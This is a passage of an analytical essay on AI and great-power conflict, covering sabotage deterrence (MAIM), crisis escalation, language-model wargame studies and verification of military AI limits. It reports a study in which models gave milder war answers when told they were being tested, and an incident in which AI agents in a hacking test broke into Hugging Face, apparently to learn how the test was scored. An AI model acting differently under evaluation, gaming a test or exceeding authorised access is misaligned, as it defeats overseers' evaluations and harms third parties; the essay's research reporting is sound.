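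Both could be right, because stopping one training run is much easier than crippling an industry. Suppose a project needs ten equal data centres for a year, and a rival destroys some of them halfway through. If the remaining centres can take over the work, losing three delays the project by about two and a half months, and losing eight delays it by two years. Spreading the work therefore matters a lot. The owner might also restore a damaged model from a saved copy within days, or move the work to commercial data centres that the attacker didn't expect it to use.

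Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing AGI. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to an attack, so it may as well carry on. Suppose that AGI would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage merely ends the project, going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. If sabotage also does 50 worth of damage to the rest of the economy, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. MAIM therefore deters best when an attack would also do damage beyond the AI project, but such an attack is more likely to start a war.

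Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the rival won't give up. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone else. This makes MAIM a way to shape and delay a race. That claim is more plausible than saying MAIM could stop a race, but much weaker than the word "assured" implies.

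### Would the threat of sabotage prevent a war or start one?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence because they see the state that seeks total power as the aggressor. They write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". The legal position depends on how close the danger is. Mueller notes that a preemptive war, fought to head off an imminent attack, may be legal, while a preventive war usually isn't. A half-finished model in a data centre looks much more like a future danger than an attack in progress.

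Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable. During the Cold War both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, so neither had to hurry. Under MAIM each side keeps itself ready to attack first. He and his RAND colleagues feared that governments would study each other's AI programmes so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought states would have a reason to race, because one that reached superintelligence before its rivals could act might be able to block their attack.

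An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a winner-takes-all race would push both governments into a "suicide region", where they know the technology is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. Each would try to launch an unfinished system before its rival does, and deterrence would fail. This conclusion follows if the winner does take everything and both governments believe it. It is much weaker if the loser still has a nuclear arsenal, and the essay does not allow for leaders who might fear extinction more than defeat.

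Hendrycks and Khoja see an opaque, heavily guarded race as the greater danger. They warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Leaving a project open to sabotage could then keep the peace by giving the weaker state a less violent way to protect itself. This argument has some merit, but the victim's response matters just as much. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require a state to know who sabotaged its project, since the damage is done either way. That may be true of deterring the project, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it can still retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country. It might also mistake an ordinary fault in a training run for sabotage.

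MAIM might work as an understanding that governments will tolerate some spying and minor interference, as they already do in other fields. The case for bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country is much weaker. In the model, nuclear retaliation makes such an attack irrational even when a decisive shift is certain, unless the attacker's leader believes their own country's survival depends on it.

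### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller's chapter sets out a wider range of options than MAIM does, grouping the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive to its rival.

Protection includes air defences, decoys, stronger cybersecurity and spare data centres, some of them in allied countries. Its effect doesn't depend on whether the rival believes a threat, but the state has to pay for it in advance, and security checks may slow the state's own research. The state also has to protect much more than the data centre, since an attacker who can't reach it may attack the power lines or blackmail an engineer instead. Mueller adds that protection deters poorly if a rival loses little by attacking, because it may then try a cyberattack that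 has only a small chance of success.

Threatening retaliation can be a less expensive way to prevent an attack, especially for countries that already have powerful armed forces. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably discourage any attempt to destroy the other side's AI industry by force. A nuclear threat is much less credible against a small act of sabotage, and no threat will deter an attacker who expects to remain unknown. Threatening only the attacker's AI laboratories may not deter it either. A state that is far behind could gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy the leader's, which Mueller and his colleagues compare to giving up a rook to take a queen.

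Reassurance is meant to change the rival's expectations about peace. The United States and China could let companies work together on some AI projects or open parts of their programmes to each other. Mueller thinks this approach may be more promising with other countries than between these two, at least in the near term. He warns that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, and that actions count for more than words. Rewards also face Fearon's commitment problem, since a state can withdraw them later. They work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well, as with trade in something each side needs every year.

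The three approaches can conflict, because a state can't protect its AI projects as well as possible and also leave them open to attack to reassure a rival. This is the biggest practical disagreement between MAIM's supporters and its critics at RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, while Mueller and Mazarr want to make them harder to attack.

Submarines that could survive a nuclear attack made both sides safer, which seems to be a reason to protect data centres and other infrastructure too. But a submarine protects a state's ability to retaliate, while a fortified data centre might protect a project that could one day take that ability away from another state. Protecting power grids, hospitals and the data centres that run existing AI services threatens rivals much less than putting a secret superintelligence project inside a mountain.

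### Planning to survive second place

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever builds it first. Their plan would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond.

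In the model, if good preparation keeps the declining state's chance of winning after the shift at 40 per cent, the threshold for an attack rises from 21 to 72 per cent. A state that expects to remain secure in second place has much less reason to start a war to avoid falling behind. This applies to China as well, so the United States might be safer if China felt able to defend itself.

That argument is difficult to make in Washington, and the strategy has practical limits too. Nobody knows which weapons AGI would make possible, so countermeasures are hard to prepare in advance. Some could also frighten a rival. The United States might build better missile defences to resist an AGI-designed attack, but they could equally protect it from retaliation after an attack of its own. Spare power supplies and backup communications would be less alarming.

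### Mutual restraint

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, not in one decisive moment, with great progress in some fields and little in others. People will still have to test discoveries and manufacture the products. He therefore worries less about one state disarming another than about a series of smaller dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing serious unintended harm.

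He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would improve its intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind. The most important part is resilience across society, from stronger cybersecurity to hospitals and power companies that can operate in a crisis. He wants each side to be able to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

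If Mazarr is right about the pace, the commitment problem is much less severe. In the model, a decline from 50 to 10 per cent can justify an attack if it happens in a single step, but never if it happens in eight. He also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. This is some of the best evidence that an attack isn't close, though the leaders who would order one may not share the experts' views.

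The promise itself does less, because a government that came to fear for its survival could break it overnight, which is the problem Fearon described. Mazarr concedes that promises would only be a start, and that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything. His advice to keep investing also partly undermines the reassurance. Each country would say it only wanted to stay level, but its rival would see more chips and better models, just as it would if the country were seeking dominance.

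Mazarr and Mueller share many of the same ideas and have criticised MAIM together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent critics would be. Still, their plans have an advantage over MAIM if nobody knows how fast AI will advance. Stronger infrastructure and better tracing of cyberattacks are useful whether progress is sudden or gradual, and they give a rival little reason to be afraid. Better tracing also makes a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong country.

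Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The US government would find this hard, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous power. Clark's worry about informing leaders applies most if those promises are true, since a better-informed rival would then be more afraid. But if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, better information should make an attack less likely.

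## How could advanced AI make a crisis harder to control?

A crisis between nuclear powers can turn into a war that neither government planned. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, for example because a machine fails. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately but crosses a line it did not know its rival had drawn. The researchers know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have often raised tensions. AI could make both kinds of escalation more likely, even if it falls far short of AGI.

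### Why armed forces might delegate too early

Scharre described the danger that armed forces that believe they are in a race will field AI before testing it properly. Expecting AGI soon adds to that danger. A navy that thinks its rival will soon plan operations in minutes may also let its software act without human approval, because approval takes time. Suppose a ship detects attacking drones five minutes before they arrive, and its crew needs four minutes to approve a response. If the rival's next drones cut that warning to three minutes, the navy has to authorise the ship's guns in advance or risk losing the ship.

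Horowitz and colleagues think risky automation will appeal most to states that fear for their second-strike capability. The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but those promises don't cover the patrol boats and warning software that can start a crisis.

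### From first alert to decision

Imagine two nuclear powers, Arland and Besmar, that both claim a strait and patrol it with unmanned boats. Neither wants to fight.

At 2.00 one night, two of the boats meet. Arland's boats answer jamming with stronger jamming, while Besmar's treat a lost radio link as an attack and call for help. Within minutes forty boats have gathered and one has rammed another. Every boat has followed its instructions, but nobody could test the two sets together because each navy keeps its instructions secret.

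A harmless case of this kind of unintended interaction occurred on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's software set the price of a biology book at about 1.27 times a competitor's price, and the competitor's software set its price just below the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one copy cost more than $23 million.

At 2.10 Besmar's image-analysis software reports that Arland's missile trucks are leaving their garages. The report may be false, or a third party may have manipulated it. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an attacker can show a neural network altered data that it misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with its training data.

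A second program confirms the report, which reassures Besmar's officers more than it should. If each program raises a false alarm one night in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same night about once in a million nights. But if both were trained on the same tampered images, they could raise false alarms together as often as one night in 1,000.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Besmar's duty officer sees a confidence score of 94 per cent and a well-written summary, and passes them on. Researchers call such over-reliance on automated systems automation bias. It contributed to three deaths in 2003, when American Patriot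 missile batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft and their crews let the missiles fire.

At 2.20 Besmar's president joins a call. A planning program recommends moving the country's missile trucks out of their garages. She can read the recommendation in a minute, but questioning it properly would take an hour, and her generals say she doesn't have an hour. They believe AI has cut the time Arland needs to find the trucks and plan a strike from a day to an hour, though Arland's missiles fly no faster than before. So she can't wait until morning to see what Arland does.

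At 2.35 she gives the order. Arland's satellites see the trucks move, and its software raises an alert that is entirely accurate.

Several safeguards had to fail that night. If there are four independent safeguards and each normally stops nine incidents in ten, only one incident in 10,000 gets past them all. If haste leaves each safeguard with only a 50% chance of stopping an incident, one in 16 gets through.

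### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models do when they play leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

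Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three newer ones in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers and moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, they also announced what they intended to do, but were free to act differently. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

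| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model made even a minimal concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. This supports the worry about shorter decision time, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

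The game's rules partly explain these results, because they gave a model that played to win good reason to escalate. Whichever side chose the more escalatory move gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

In a test without such a score, models were much more cautious about using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use less than 2 per cent of the time.

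The two studies' results differ partly because one counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. Even with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision, about 47 per cent of games would include it. Differences in rules, scenarios and models probably explain the rest of the gap.

Inconsistent answers may matter more to a staff officer than the averages. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one firm recommendation and may not know that asking again would have produced a different one.

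A model's advice can also change with the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that was already winning against a defenceless opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine launched in most runs regardless of language. In the game, launching was the winning move and the opponent could not retaliate, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis. But they suggest that two allies could give the same model the same facts in different languages and get opposite advice.

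Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. They reran a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent when they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, and by 48 per cent when they reduced the randomness of its answers. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But the added instruction was fewer than 50 words long, and a careless or hostile user might push a model towards escalation just as easily.

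### What the simulations cannot show

None of these experiments shows what a president would do. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne cites an earlier comparison, by Lamparth and others, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. A real leader can stall, telephone the rival or offer a secret deal. In 1962 John F. Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, the kind of concession no model made in Payne's games. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

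The simulations are better evidence about the advice a leader might receive, but models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. Their answers averaged 20.7 out of 100, but the average fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values.

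The models' apparent priorities changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. A defence ministry that tests a model openly may get a misleading picture of how it will behave in use, though Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

### Telling an accident from an attack

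Payne also built accidents into his game. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being more escalatory than the player had chosen, and only that player learned it was an accident. At 10 per cent, a side that makes seven such moves has a better than even chance of at least one accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes, respectively.

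Real AI agents have now caused similar incidents. In June 2026, agents entered an Australian government portal without authorisation. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August, METR reported that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

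If those agents had broken into a military network during the crisis in the strait, Besmar would probably have traced the attack to Arland. Arland's government would have asked its AI companies, which might have denied it in good faith for a week. The true explanation, that the software was trying to understand its exam, would also have been hard to believe. The AI-incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could help only once the agents' owner knew what they had done.

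A crisis also makes a government more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose that in any week there is a 1 per cent chance that stray AI agents from a rival country break into a network, and a 1 per cent chance that the rival breaks in deliberately. A break-in is then equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If a crisis raises the weekly chance of an attack to 20 per cent, the same break-in is about 95 per cent likely to be deliberate. More frequent accidents would make an accident a more plausible explanation, but would also make it easier for real attackers to claim that a break-in was accidental.

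A state could also make the opposite mistake. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, and would then overestimate its chances in a war.

### Could better information calm a crisis?

Better software might have stopped the crisis in the strait at 2.10. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and that it could process warnings quickly enough to give leaders more time. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the crews never received the notice. A fairly simple program that checked radar tracks against such notices might have ended the alarm in seconds.

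Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might be less prone than people to the biases that cause misperception, and Sarah Kreps expects it to help governments predict how a rival will interpret their moves. Payne's games give mixed evidence for this. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But in two games with deadlines, Gemini lost after noting that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats and predicting a milder move than GPT-5.2 made. Human leaders may be even harder to predict, because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from.

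Better warning from AI would calm a crisis only if officers had tested the software on rare and misleading cases, the software showed them its evidence and level of uncertainty, and leaders used the time it saved to think. If AI cuts the time needed to assess an alert from ten minutes to two, a president gains eight minutes to decide, but she loses that time if her generals want the order sooner. If her missiles are vulnerable, she may even use the better warning to launch earlier.

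It also matters who has the information. If only Arland has it, Besmar may fear that the sensors providing it will also guide a disarming strike. Sharing warning data would reduce that fear, but this is hard to arrange even when both sides want it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened.

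## Could limits on military AI be verified?

A government that limits its own military AI takes a risk unless it can check that its rivals have done the same. Few arms agreements of any kind exist, perhaps because states expect each other to cheat in secret. A state that isn't cheating could prove it by letting inspectors in, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why so few do.

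### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see what an attacker needs to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 to a state that complies, and that cheating is worth 30 if nobody notices and nothing if somebody does. The state gains more by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. If a rival's spies and satellites would detect cheating only 40 per cent of the time, the rival will insist on inspections. The state will accept thorough enough inspections if they would reveal secrets worth only 3, but if the secrets are worth 12, it is better off with no agreement.

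Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Iraq obstructed these visits, and senior American officials took that as evidence that it still had something to hide.

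Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so only inspections would have worked, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

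The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a narrower inspection can help. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe similar equipment that measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the two missiles looked identical from outside.

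Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspector, better sensors or more open societies could also make inspections less dangerous. But a neutral inspector has to be secure, and the United States reportedly used the inspections in Iraq to spy. Openness helps less when only one side is open. During the Cold War, American officials believed the Soviet Union could learn more about the United States from outside than the United States could learn about the Soviet Union, and officials might say the same about China today.

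### The dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspections are harder for some technologies than for others. If the military version of a technology looks like the civilian one, inspectors need to look more closely. If armed forces and businesses use the technology everywhere, a close look reveals more secrets. The paper classifies 24 military technologies by these two properties, and the table gives examples.

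| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range ballistic missiles | Warships, combat aircraft |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology | Cyber weapons, modern spacecraft |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone" because states have reached almost no arms control agreements there. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that the inspections needed to try would reveal too much about other American space systems.

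Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. An AI system's purpose may be visible only in its code, and the same code may run both a warehouse and a missile battery. Their evidence for a general pattern is fairly good, but it can't show that technology alone caused each failure. The satellite talks, for example, took place while relations between the superpowers were often bad.

### Nuclear and biological arms control

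Nuclear technology is the most encouraging precedent, because its civilian and military uses also look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1967 an American official explained that intelligence agencies could often find nuclear plants but usually couldn't tell what went on inside. Most states therefore accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This posed little military risk, since inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about an army or an air force. West Germany worried about industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb.

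The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons decades of talks have not produced one. Governments and private companies are both involved, laboratories all over the world can do the research, and most of the equipment has peaceful uses. They think limits on military AI will probably be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

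Verification is much more promising for the training of AI models than for what happens afterwards. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which governments can look for as they look for uranium enrichment plants. A finished model is harder to track because, as with a germ, anyone who gets hold of a copy can make more.

### A cartel for military AI

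In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail, because its inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise. Members would mark military systems cryptographically and run them on separate networks or special chips. They would also audit each other and refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that didn't follow the rules.

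Governments have made military and civilian technologies easier to tell apart before, though usually for reasons other than verification. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles stood on launch sites much like those for space rockets. By the 1970s, both countries kept their missiles in underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets still stood above ground.

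Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. An AI company might likewise accept the cartel's rules to keep its military customers.

A serious weakness of the proposal is that a state could cheat by leaving the mark off its military systems, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if the first state to build AGI didn't gain a massive advantage and if disguising weapons brought no large or lasting benefit. It would therefore be least useful if AGI did give the first state such an advantage, which is what people who fear an AGI race worry about most. Current American policy also works against the proposal, since the Pentagon is hurrying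 to adopt commercial models.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

Other researchers hope to avoid some of these problems by checking the computing hardware. Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run then needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A state that wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips draw about 45 megawatts, a load that is hard to hide and roughly equal to that of 37,000 American homes.

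Hiding a violation gets easier every year as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that initially needs about 32,000 chips will need about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after two years, and fewer than 1,000 chips after a little more than three.

A cheat could get around the limit by waiting for better algorithms. With 3,000 hidden chips, the training run would take more than two and a half years if it started now. If it started a year later, it would take less than 11 months, so the cheat would finish sooner despite the wait. A fixed limit on computing can therefore delay a dangerous capability for a few years, but can't prevent it permanently. Governments could lower the limit each year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary companies.

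### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would first need to check who has the most advanced chips. Only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, powerful chips and the data centres that use them. A gap in the register would suggest a hidden data centre.

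The count would have to be very accurate, because if the world had five million such chips, the 3,600 needed after two years would be fewer than one in a thousand. A state could also buy chips through front companies, build a secret factory or use old chips. Shavit (2023) warned in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might never find some of them. A register of new chips needs diplomacy more than new technology, and Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow fairly quickly. But the unregistered chips would take years to wear out or become too slow to matter.

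Governments can already use satellite images to look for the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of large data centres. A 45-megawatt site is hard to disguise completely, but a state could split a training run between ten 4.5-megawatt sites, which would slow it somewhat, or hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Power use also doesn't show whether a data centre is training a weapons model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a useful supplement to stronger checks.

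### Checking what the chips did

Shavit suggests checking what a known data centre has been doing by making each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The owner would keep a full record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would randomly sample chips and check that repeating the declared training would produce the weights in the snapshots. The owner would hand over only digital fingerprints of its records, and the two sides would make the comparison together securely, so the model and data could stay secret.

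With random sampling, inspectors would need to check only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip in the run keeps a trace of it, inspectors who check 140 chips at random have about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one that was used. If the run used only 3,600 chips, they would have to check about 1,300 for the same chance.

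The weak point is the declared record, because a cheat might design false data and code that pass a partial check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems. Even if the record is honest, repeating the computation may not reproduce it exactly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. The method also does not cover unregistered chips or small training runs.

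Baker and colleagues also describe equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that secure computers could compare it with the declared work. Other sensors would measure power use, which should match the total for all declared jobs. But if the sensors left 11 per cent of a 45-megawatt data centre's power unexplained, those 5 megawatts would be enough to hide the 3,600-chip run. An operator could also claim that its software was inefficient and secretly use the spare capacity. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently each job could have run.

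After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical checks until there is much more research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready. Verification could then start sooner, but inspectors would need access that states have usually refused.

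### Devices on the chips

Aarne and Petrie want to add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a case that disables it if anyone tampers with it. The device could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule, for example by halting a training run above a set size. If it worked, it would give more direct evidence than any of the other methods.

Rival governments would first have to trust the device. The US National Security Agency has long been suspected of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and China would expect the same of an American chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and that the chip would work only when the two processors agreed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart about one device in every thousand. If a state had secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would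 have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance rises to about 97 per cent for 3,600 altered devices, but is only 0.1 per cent for a single one. One altered device might still be enough to steal a powerful model, although a secret training run would need many.

Some commercial chips already have basic security features, but those features weren't designed to convince a hostile government. Even if the United States and China agreed on a design in 2028, most chips in use in 2030 would probably be older ones. If AGI arrives by then, the new design will come too late to govern how companies build it.

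A foreign government might also abuse a device that can stop forbidden training runs, using it to shut down another country's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it, but an armed force that depends on these chips may not be reassured.

### Testing the models

The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. An agreement might therefore also require tests, such as measuring how much a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Companies already run such tests on their own models. But a rival government would need proof that the company tested the model it actually uses and did not train it further afterwards.

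Even an honest test can mislead, because models can give much milder answers when told they are being tested, as Chupilkin's experiment on decisions about war showed. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the neutron measurements used on Soviet missiles, which experts on both sides could check for themselves. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't yet prove that a model lacks one, and researchers have no reliable way to show in advance that a model won't recommend a catastrophic escalation.

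### Asking people

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend need no new hardware: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and ordinary spying. These can catch kinds of cheating that sensors miss, including hidden data centres. But a state can weaken them by choosing loyal staff and frightening the rest.

A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. AI that automates research could therefore make it easier for governments to keep projects secret, because fewer people would have to know about them.

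### Running a finished model

All these checks work best on training, but an armed force gets its advantage from using the finished model. Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. At the speed used earlier, one chip could produce 1,000 tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, eight chips could produce almost 70 million tokens a day, far more than the staff of a military headquarters could read. The chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens and about 1/4,000 of the power used by the training run.

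A state could run a model on eight chips hidden in a cupboard at a military base. These don't have to be registered AI chips, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it. Shavit accepts that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it without detection and run it on consumer hardware. Inspectors might still notice a state running hundreds of thousands of copies for a cyber campaign, since that takes a large data centre. They would probably miss a model used to plan one air campaign or find one flaw in a rival's command system.

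Even if inspectors found the eight chips, they might learn little about what the army used them for, because the same model could both summarise supply reports and choose targets. To find out whether it was choosing targets, inspectors would have to read the army's prompts, which no army would allow.

### Which limits could be checked?

Governments could already use satellites and spies to check a ban on very large new data centres, or a promise to announce them. They could also keep a rough count of new chips if the countries that make them cooperated. These checks would catch a rival that cheated on a large scale, but not one that was patient and had a few thousand hidden chips.

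More research is needed on how to verify limits on the size of training runs, rules about training data, and requirements to test models before widespread use. The hardest part is showing that declared work is genuine, without revealing it, in a way that would convince a rival that expects to be cheated. Governments could start with trials at a few data centres while the research continues.

Some limits may never be verifiable. If a drone needs a person's approval to fire, a software update may be enough to remove that requirement, so an inspection today is weak evidence of how the drone will work next week. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is even harder to check, because inspectors would have to study the systems that an attacker would most like to disable. States can still make such promises without expecting proof from each other, and may keep them out of self-interest.

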